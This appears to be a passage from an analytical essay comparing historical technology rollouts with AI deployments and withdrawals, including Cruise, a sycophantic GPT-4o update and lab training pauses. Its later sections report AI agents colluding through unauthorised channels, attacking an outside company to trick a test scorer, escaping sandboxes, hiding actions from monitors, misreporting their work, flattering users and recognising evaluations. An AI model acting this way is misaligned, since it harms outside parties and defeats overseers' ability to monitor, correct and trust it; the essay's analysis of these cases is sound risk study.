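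Korzekwa warns that his writing is more confident than his beliefs, and all three estimates are open to challenge. The proposal for Covid-19 challenge trials appeared in March 2020 and, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, persuaded many people outside medicine that the trials could save months. But a challenge trial uses a few young, healthy volunteers, so it reveals little about rare side effects or older people, who were most at risk. Doses were also scarce until well into 2021. Earlier approval would have saved some lives, but fewer than were lost in a month.

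Korzekwa attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight. That is hard to reconcile with the industry's own records, which show that falling demand, expensive credit and premature scale-up also caused much of the increase. The estimate for geoengineering assumes that it would work without serious side effects, which the blocked experiments were meant to investigate.

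Opponents of geoengineering object to experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but nobody can show this without experiments. By preventing small-scale tests for fear of where they will lead, opponents commit themselves to a policy without evidence they could have had. The groundnut planners did the same when they skipped a small-scale test because they were in a hurry.

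Excessive caution and haste can also have similar causes. Companies tend to move too fast when they escape part of the harm, and regulators tend to move too slowly because, as Korzekwa points out, they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. In the earlier worked example, society should skip the pilot if the product yields 15 a period, because the expected harm is only 12. But a regulator who counts the full harm and less than 80 percent of the benefit will insist on the pilot.

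### Which conditions separate the cases?

The table compares twelve historical deployments on six conditions that might explain why some lasted. A "yes" always means that the condition should favour success.

| Case | Evidence kept pace with growth | Realistic test first | Easy to stop | Stopping rule | Independent body able to stop it | Deciders shared the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | | | | | | |
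| Danish small turbines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| French reactors | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Salk vaccine | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| **Ended in retreat** | | | | | | |
| Groundnut scheme | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Great Leap Forward | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| American reactors | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
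| California wind boom | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Home insulation | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Robodebt | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Dengvaxia | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |

Two conditions best separate the deployments that lasted from those that ended in retreat. All four that lasted had at least a partly realistic test before they went ahead, compared with three of the eight that ended in retreat. Three of the four that lasted had an independent body with the power to stop them, compared with one of the eight others. Both conditions plausibly help by letting people find and repair a fault before it discredits the whole technology.

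The other conditions are less informative. Almost every deployment grew faster than the evidence for it, including two that lasted, so speed alone doesn't explain failure. Most of the failed programmes were easy to stop, which probably limited the damage but did not prevent it. Hardly anyone set a clear stopping rule in advance, so we can't tell from these cases whether one helps. Whether the deployers shared in any harm doesn't distinguish the lasting deployments from the failures well either. American law shielded Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits, but their vaccines still went through careful trials, probably because regulators required them.

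France is an exception to the pattern. Its reactor programme may have lasted partly because no independent body could have stopped it.

Twelve cases can support only a weak inference. If the four bodies with the power to stop a deployment had been distributed randomly among the cases, there would have been a 1 in 15 chance of at least three falling among the four deployments that lasted. But checking six conditions gives roughly a 34 percent chance of finding at least one pattern that strong by luck, if the conditions are independent and each has the same odds.

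The result also depends heavily on how the 737 MAX is classified, which is debatable, and this makes the finding less reliable. Airlines resumed flying the repaired aircraft, much as doctors resumed using the Salk vaccine. The main difference is that the aircraft was suspended for twenty months and the vaccine for a few weeks. If the MAX counts as a deployment that lasted, the odds of the pattern arising by chance fall from 1 in 15 to 1 in 99.

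Other explanations are possible. Medicine and aviation have strong regulators because they have long experience of accidents, and that experience may help more than the regulators do. Some technologies may have lasted simply because they worked. The ratings are also vulnerable to hindsight, since a test can seem more realistic once the product has succeeded. A more convincing study would have people rate a large sample of deployments from documents written at the time, without knowing the outcomes.

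## AI systems deployed and withdrawn, 2023 to 2026

Companies can withdraw an AI system far more quickly than a utility can abandon a half-built reactor, and several have withdrawn one since 2023. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies themselves. Regulators examined one case closely, independent researchers studied part of another, and press reports cover most of the rest. Robodebt was also automated, but it applied a fixed formula that a lawyer could read and reject. The systems here learned much of their behaviour from data, so their makers had to test them to find the faults.

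### Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running driverless cars on the same streets. The city's fire chief objected that robotaxis got in her crews' way, but in August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for rides at any hour across the city. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

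On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car then pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise and Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, said the car did this because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Exponent also found a mapping error, in which the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

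The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision, saying, among other reasons, that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then stopped all driving nationwide. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a video and let the officials ask questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead officials.

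*On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the law firm that wrote the report. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's, so it can't show whether GM's revenue hopes hurried the expansion. Press coverage doesn't fill the gap. Luu compared the report with five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who had not read it.

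Smart Cities Dive lists separate inquiries by the Justice Department, the securities regulator, the federal road safety agency and the Public Utilities Commission. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false written report about the crash, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The law firm's finding about intent concerned the meetings, so it and the admission can both be true, but the admission makes the company look considerably worse.

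Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by the time of the collision. In the United States, about 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven, so at the average rate there would have been about 0.06 deaths over Cruise's distance. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have had a better than even chance of driving that far without a death. Cruise therefore could not have known from its mileage how often its cars would kill someone. It could have simulated what a car would do with a person underneath it, which would have been more useful than driving another million miles.

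In December 2024, GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business instead of restarting the deployment, which competitive pressure had helped to speed up. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition from other robotaxi companies.

Waymo had permission from the same regulators to run the same service in the same city, and it kept expanding. By the end of 2025 it was carrying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Waymo's own researchers reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. At average human rates, fewer than one death would be expected over that distance, so the result is good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths.

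Waymo's cars have also made dangerous mistakes. The company recalled their software in late 2025 after they had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, but it fixed the fault without suspending the service. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so it had about two more years of experience with paying passengers than Cruise when San Francisco opened to driverless services, which probably helped. Waymo may also have been lucky that no other driver knocked a pedestrian under one of its cars while regulators were deciding how far to trust the industry.

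### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at about that time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

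OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually specific about what the company knew before the launch.

| Check before launch | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No reason to block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
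| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off" |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

Managers gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' doubts, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. The experts' warning was vaguer than the ones about Kongwa's rainfall or Robodebt's legality, because they had not named sycophancy as the problem and several were more worried about changes in tone and style.

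Even a larger user trial could not have shown whether the model was too sycophantic, because the trial measured approval, and people tend to approve of an assistant that flatters them. The training had the same weakness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

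No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of its tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares the company's statements with its actions, but it relies on public reports. OpenAI's statement that it overruled its own experts is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent this. OpenAI explained less about why it was in a hurry. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not mention a rival or a deadline in its post.

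Restoring the old version did not undo any decisions that users had made on the model's advice. Objections from people who depend on a model can also make it hard to withdraw, even when the company could technically do so in a day. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when metrics look good, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes address the faults it found. But the company also wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that it would "keep moving quickly" to fix issues. In effect, it decided to keep learning partly from real use.

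### Workplace systems that companies dropped

In May 2026 Starbucks discontinued an AI stock-counting tool used across its North American stores because the tool kept mislabelling and miscounting items. Ford rehired 300 veteran quality inspectors after AI cameras for spotting vehicle defects failed to meet its standards. Both accounts come from Financial Express, which includes no outside test of either system. Ford's reversal depended on experienced inspectors being willing to return, and a company that took ten years to discover that its cameras were poor might have nobody to rehire.

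Fast-food chains had mixed results with software that takes drive-through orders. TechTarget's *AI deployments gone wrong* reports that McDonald's tried such a system, developed with IBM, at roughly 100 restaurants and stopped in July 2024 because it was not accurate enough. McDonald's has more than 40,000 restaurants, so this was a small test that served its purpose.

People mocked Taco Bell's AI ordering system when it accepted an order for 18,000 cups of water, but the chain's owner, Yum! Brands, kept using it. Executives say the technology now runs at 300 to 500 locations and has handled more than 2 million orders. At that volume, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 200 absurd orders, any of which might go viral, so viral mistakes are very weak evidence of whether a system works.

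The most expensive workplace reversal came earlier, at Zillow, an American property website that began buying homes in 2018 at prices set with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm overvalued homes in some regions and performed poorly when local prices changed rapidly. TechTarget puts the losses at more than $500 million. Zillow closed the home-buying business in 2021 and cut a quarter of its workforce.

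It is hard to say how common such reversals are, because surveys define failure very differently. Financial Express cites research suggesting that as many as 95 percent of company AI projects have yet to deliver what their owners intended at scale. The source is probably an MIT review of more than 300 publicly disclosed projects in 2025, reported by TechTarget. It found that only 5 percent of the pilots studied were generating millions of dollars in value. Some of the others were still in trials, and a project that has not yet made millions has not necessarily failed. Very few of them may have been abruptly withdrawn.

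In research by Salesforce, which sells AI products, only 28 percent of respondents worldwide said they had experienced an unsuccessful AI pilot. If the typical respondent had seen three pilots, about one pilot in ten would have failed. In India, 38 percent of respondents said they had experienced an unsuccessful pilot, although Financial Express reports that Indian companies had largely avoided big public reversals. Indian companies may have tried more uses of AI. But both findings would also be expected if they tested more before expanding, since they would then have more failed pilots and fewer failed rollouts.

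In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined why organisations stop building or using AI systems. They sorted the reasons in the literature into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from the people affected, technical problems in development, internal priorities, lack of resources, and the law. They then collected cases from a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that many organisations had stopped for reasons that had little to do with ethics. An earlier study they discuss covered 40 public cases, and in most of them organisations had dropped the system because of actual or possible harm. Public cases probably overstate how often harm is the reason, because a project that ran out of money or never had good enough data would seldom attract public attention.

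### AI agents that reached outside systems during tests

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In 2026 several laboratories discovered that agents had gained access to other organisations' computers without permission during cybersecurity tests. The developers or their testing partners had usually switched off the safeguards used in released products to measure what the models could do.

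In the largest incident, between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

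Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, says that the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This is the best-checked of the laboratory incidents because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether the planned repairs would be enough. The investigation also excluded the agents' use of similar channels in training, which OpenAI has said had been going on since May. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry would have to trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

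Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left internet access open. A few days later the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in those incidents, had also taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, adds that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, which it also traced to an outside tester's mistake.

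Anthropic's first account was incomplete and too generous. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as bad. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wider access than it had at OpenAI.

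The January incident took about seven months to come to light. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the finished model in February without knowing what the early version had done. Problems with AI often surface much sooner than problems with reactors or vaccines, as the sycophantic update showed, but this one took longer to surface than the time between one model and the next. Most of the delay was avoidable, because the evidence was already in the company's files and nobody had looked.

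### The training pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and earns rewards for success.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | All changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
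| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, from September | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before the April freeze, the company had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Some could be solved by cheating, and a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of its tasks for problems ranging from loopholes to broken instructions, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic checks. The formal models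 predict trouble when deployment grows faster than evidence, and in this case the same problem arose during training, before any release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from pausing, and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Earlier that year, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and halted most new product features.

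OpenAI's new rules also include an explicit stopping rule, which hardly any of the historical cases had. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Soon afterwards, on 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. They did learn of the problem on the same day, whereas in January nobody had noticed anything.

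OpenAI then paused training in September and set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The company said the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. When it announced this on 23 October, it said it had already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

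By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted its cybersecurity tests and most of its reinforcement learning, though some high-risk tasks still needed a manual review.

It is unclear whether the repairs were good enough. According to the Reuters report, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Eleven days is long enough to fix known faults and search hard for new ones, but too short to show that a kind of misbehaviour that once went unnoticed for seven months has stopped.

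### Astra, delayed and then shelved

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the highest level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that week, limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

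OpenAI followed a rule it had written in advance, to its own disadvantage. But it also ran most of the tests, interpreted them and decided when the safeguards were good enough, all within four weeks. The main outside evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's simulation of the July tests, an earlier model called GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But Mint reports that in different simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than earlier models to carry out an unauthorised attack. Evidently, a model that does perfectly on a test based on the last incident can still do worse on a test its developer didn't design.

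OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it said that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. It was a different model from the one that had escaped its restrictions eight days earlier. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

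All of this comes from OpenAI, mainly through an interview that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave to the Wall Street Journal. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the test results. Jain said that a model that gives up too easily on hard tasks is less useful, but one trained to persist is more likely to take unauthorised actions. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to give up a launch, but GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a strong product to sell. Shelving a model would be much harder for a company that had fallen behind.

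### Pressure to continue and pressure to slow down

The laboratories had strong commercial reasons to keep going. Nolan (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as bitter rivals, and each risked losing customers if it paused. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regarded defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the abilities that made Astra dangerous were among those the company most wanted to sell.

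Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, describes further pressures in an article for Mint. Companies have spent so much on computing power that they need revenue soon. American laboratories fear that Chinese ones, a few months behind, will catch up. Many people in the industry also believe that the first company to build a model that can improve itself will stay ahead permanently. Rajan doubts this, because the lead has changed hands often and rivals can hire one another's staff. If he is right, the companies are overestimating the value of winning and accepting risks for an advantage that might last a month or two.

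Some politicians pushed for restraint instead. Rajan notes that many American political leaders were demanding a pause on approvals for new data centres. According to Rep. Lieu's office, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

The strongest calls to slow down came from inside the industry. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter asking for more coordination on the pace of development. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other industry leaders called for slower progress. Anthropic wants a lawful way for companies to slow down together and verify that the others are doing so. These requests fit the formal models of races, in which a company may prefer mutual restraint but gain little by stopping alone. They don't prove that either company would accept a binding limit, and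 OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own on 31 August, when most of the work had resumed. A rival that doesn't know about a pause can't respond by slowing down too. The pauses were therefore repairs each company made for its own reasons, not the start of mutual restraint.

### How the AI cases meet the four tests

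| Case | Wide use came before available evidence | Identifiable pressure | Small-scale test missing, too small or ignored | Abrupt retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Starbucks stock counting | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Ford inspection cameras | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
| McDonald's drive-throughs | No | Partly | No | No |
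| Agents in laboratory tests | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Yes | No | No |

Cruise is the closest match to the historical pattern, though its cars had driven millions of miles before the city-wide expansion. The GPT-4o update meets the first test because a check for sycophancy would have taken little time. It is weaker on the second, since a company can also be careless without being under pressure. The published facts about Starbucks and Ford show that each company changed course, but not how it had decided to go ahead.

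The McDonald's and GPT-6.1 Astra cases do not fit the pattern. In both, the company stopped before wide use because a test gave a bad result, which the groundnut planners and the Robodebt officials failed to do. Newspapers covered these decisions alongside the real withdrawals, as further evidence of trouble with AI. A company has less reason to halt a release if it expects halting to damage its reputation as much as a failed release would.

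The laboratory incidents don't fit the tests well, because the tests assume that a technology does little harm until it is deployed. In these incidents, the small-scale trial itself did the harm. The agents had no customers, and outside organisations had never agreed to take part. Withholding models like these from the market no longer keeps the public out of experiments with them, so developers need evidence earlier, when they decide whether to give a model tools and somewhere to use them for the first time.

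## How far the historical cases apply to AI

People who worry about how fast companies deploy AI often point to earlier technologies. Their argument from precedent usually has this form:

1. Past deployments with certain features tended to end in harm and an abrupt retreat. The features include pressure from rivals, harm that falls mostly on outsiders, and use that grows faster than evidence.
2. AI deployment has these features.
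3. AI deployment is therefore at similar risk.

The historical evidence that haste leads to failure is weaker than it looks. Collections of failures leave out hasty deployments that succeeded, and two of the four lasting deployments in the comparison of twelve cases also grew faster than the evidence about them. The studies of drug approvals and protein structures support the narrower claim that pressure makes hidden faults more likely.

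A feature is a useful warning only if it is more common in failures than in successes. Suppose 10 percent of large deployments end in a damaging retreat, and 90 percent of those failures had all the features on the list. If 45 percent of successful deployments had them too, finding them in a new deployment should raise its estimated risk from 10 to about 18 percent. If 80 percent of successful deployments had them, the estimate should rise only to 11 percent. The numbers are invented, because nobody has counted the features in a representative sample. But the same reasoning applies to AI, which could closely resemble the failures and still be only slightly more likely to fail than other technologies.

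### What AI deployment shares with past cases

*Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected this and said that no one is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. He may be right that nobody orders them to, but the risk of losing customers to a faster rival can still put pressure on a company.

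Outsiders also bear some of the harm. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's agents attacked it. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj gives another example, in which an AI system hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

Whether AI adoption is running ahead of the evidence is more disputed. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022, according to United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that past technologies spread slowly and unpredictably. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there have to be careful. On this view, the number of hospitals or power companies that let AI make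 important decisions is a better measure of exposure than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

The evidence that careful organisations wait for proof before adopting a technology is mixed. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before a 2021 study found that it missed two thirds of cases at one hospital system. Slow adoption also gives less protection when suppliers can change a product remotely. A hospital might spend three years deciding whether to use a model and then receive a new version overnight, much as an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic reached its users within two days.

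### Where AI differs

Even if AI shares the features of past failures, other differences could make it safer or more dangerous than they were.

| Difference | Effect on risk | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| A company can withdraw a model on its own servers within hours | Lower | Recall of Cutter's vaccine |
| Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public | Higher | Cutter's vaccine after injection |
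| One model serves many purposes | Higher risk of simultaneous failure | One faulty design in every 737 MAX |
| A model may behave differently when it detects a test | Higher | Faked plots in the Great Leap Forward |
| Abilities change between testing and use | Higher | Expansion of the MAX's flight software |
| Developers can record and search everything a model does | Lower, if someone looks | The protein archive |

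Whether a company can reverse an AI deployment depends largely on how it released the model. If it published the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, anyone with a copy can run the model. If the company later finds a dangerous fault, it can release a corrected version, but it can't make people switch to it or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

When many organizations share one AI model, they are more likely to all have a flawed system at once. This is easy to miss because the average number of flawed systems doesn't change. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different diagnostic system, and each system independently has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw. On average one hospital will have a flawed system, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, with the same 10 percent chance of a flaw, the average is still one, but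 the chance that all ten have a flawed system is 10 percent.

In 1970, most of the American maize crop shared a trait that made it vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that destroyed about 15 percent of the harvest.

Variety also makes faults easier to detect and work around. Having several manufacturers helped officials trace the 1955 polio cases to Cutter and let doctors pause the Janssen vaccine in 2021 without stopping vaccination. If everyone uses the same AI model, there is no unaffected group for comparison and nothing to switch to. But the company can repair a shared model for everyone at once.

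The most serious difference is that an AI model may behave differently during a test than in use. This matters because a realistic test was one of the two conditions that best separated the lasting deployments from the failures. Volkswagen did something similar with ordinary software, programming millions of diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their pollution only while it lasted. Its engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model could learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

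Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better during it, but if it does, even a million clean trials are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

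Changes in ability after testing have a clearer historical precedent. Boeing made the MAX's flight software four times as powerful after engineers had assessed the original version. AI developers change their systems' abilities far more often, by updating a model or connecting it to new tools. Users can also discover abilities that the developer never tested. A safety test therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, with the tools it had at the time.

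### Is public release a small-scale test?

OpenAI has long argued that gradual public release is a way of testing AI on a small scale. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company wrote that releasing a series of increasingly capable models, rather than one very powerful model after years in the laboratory, would give people and governments time to adapt and let developers learn from real use. Gans's model of adoption supports this argument when the harms appear only in wide use and a company can reverse them.

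But OpenAI has mostly increased its models' abilities gradually, not the number of people using them. ChatGPT was a modest technical advance on models that developers could already use, yet it went from no users to a million in less than a week. A release that large can serve as a small-scale test only if the company gets the results before it has committed itself to wide use. Avoiding that commitment becomes harder as people come to depend on the product, as OpenAI discovered when users demanded GPT-4o back.

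AI companies could easily test new versions on a small share of users. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, 1 percent of them was 5 million people. If a harm did not occur among those 5 million, the company could be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the risk was below about 1 in 1.7 million. Few technologies have been so easy to test for rare faults. But the method works only for harms that appear quickly and that the company measures, and in its trial of the sycophantic update, OpenAI measured whether users liked it.

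United Nations University calls the public release of generative AI "one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in human history". It argues that companies should have concentrated first on scientific uses, where researchers check the results. In its view, public uses should have followed in phases, starting with the least risky, after governments had prepared education programmes and ways to identify AI-generated content.

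The same article concedes that nobody could have kept AI inside research institutions. Companies were releasing models that anyone could run, and a developer that held back would have lost its market to less careful rivals. The public would also have missed benefits such as tools for disabled people. Scientific use isn't always safer. Peer review can catch a false result, but it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into another organisation's computers during an experiment.

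The release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 shows how rivals limit a cautious developer. OpenAI released four versions of increasing size over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. In August, before OpenAI released the largest version, two computer science graduates published their own copy of it. OpenAI still learned something from the earlier stages, but it no longer controlled when the public would get the most capable version.

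Gradual release of an AI model can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the victims of a fraudster who uses the model, and the developer may never hear about it. In a vaccine trial, by contrast, volunteers consent and doctors monitor what happens to them. Gradual release is most convincing as a test when users bear the risks themselves, the harm appears quickly, and the company can undo it. It is least convincing for models with published weights and for agents that can reach other people's systems.

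### Is AI safety an engineering problem?

Dina reports that Huang sees the attack on Hugging Face as two engineering problems. The first was containment, meaning that testers should have isolated the agents properly. The second was alignment, which Huang described as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. He thinks companies should not ship products they can't control, and that if they can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supports outside safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into checking designs, whereas most AI laboratories put 80 percent into making their models more capable.

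The historical cases partly support treating safety as an engineering problem, because engineers usually had a remedy, such as comparing two sensors on the 737 MAX or avoiding metal staples in foil insulation. But in both cases the people in charge did not act on a warning. Treating safety as engineering helps people find a remedy, but it doesn't give managers a reason to use it.

Huang answers that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. In the worked example of a product with a hidden flaw, liability would solve the problem if the firm expected to pay for at least five-sixths of the harm. That expectation is plausible for a faulty car, but much less so for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth or for harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

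Huang has also dismissed the most serious warnings. When the podcast host Ezra Klein mentioned the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy society, Huang said it had no basis in science and called such statements irresponsible. He pointed to Hinton's earlier advice to stop training radiologists, which proved wrong. But Huang himself put the risk that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*), and no study supports that number either. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, which is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of his confidence.

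### The "Late lessons" reports

Andrew Maynard, a risk scientist, replied to Huang in September 2026 with an online collection, *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026). It compares Huang's position with the European Environment Agency's two "Late lessons from early warnings" reports, which contain more than thirty histories of hazardous technologies. Anthropic's model Claude prepared much of the material at Maynard's request, and he reviewed it. Claude wrote the main essay, *We've been here before*, which shouldn't be taken as Maynard's own views. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument.

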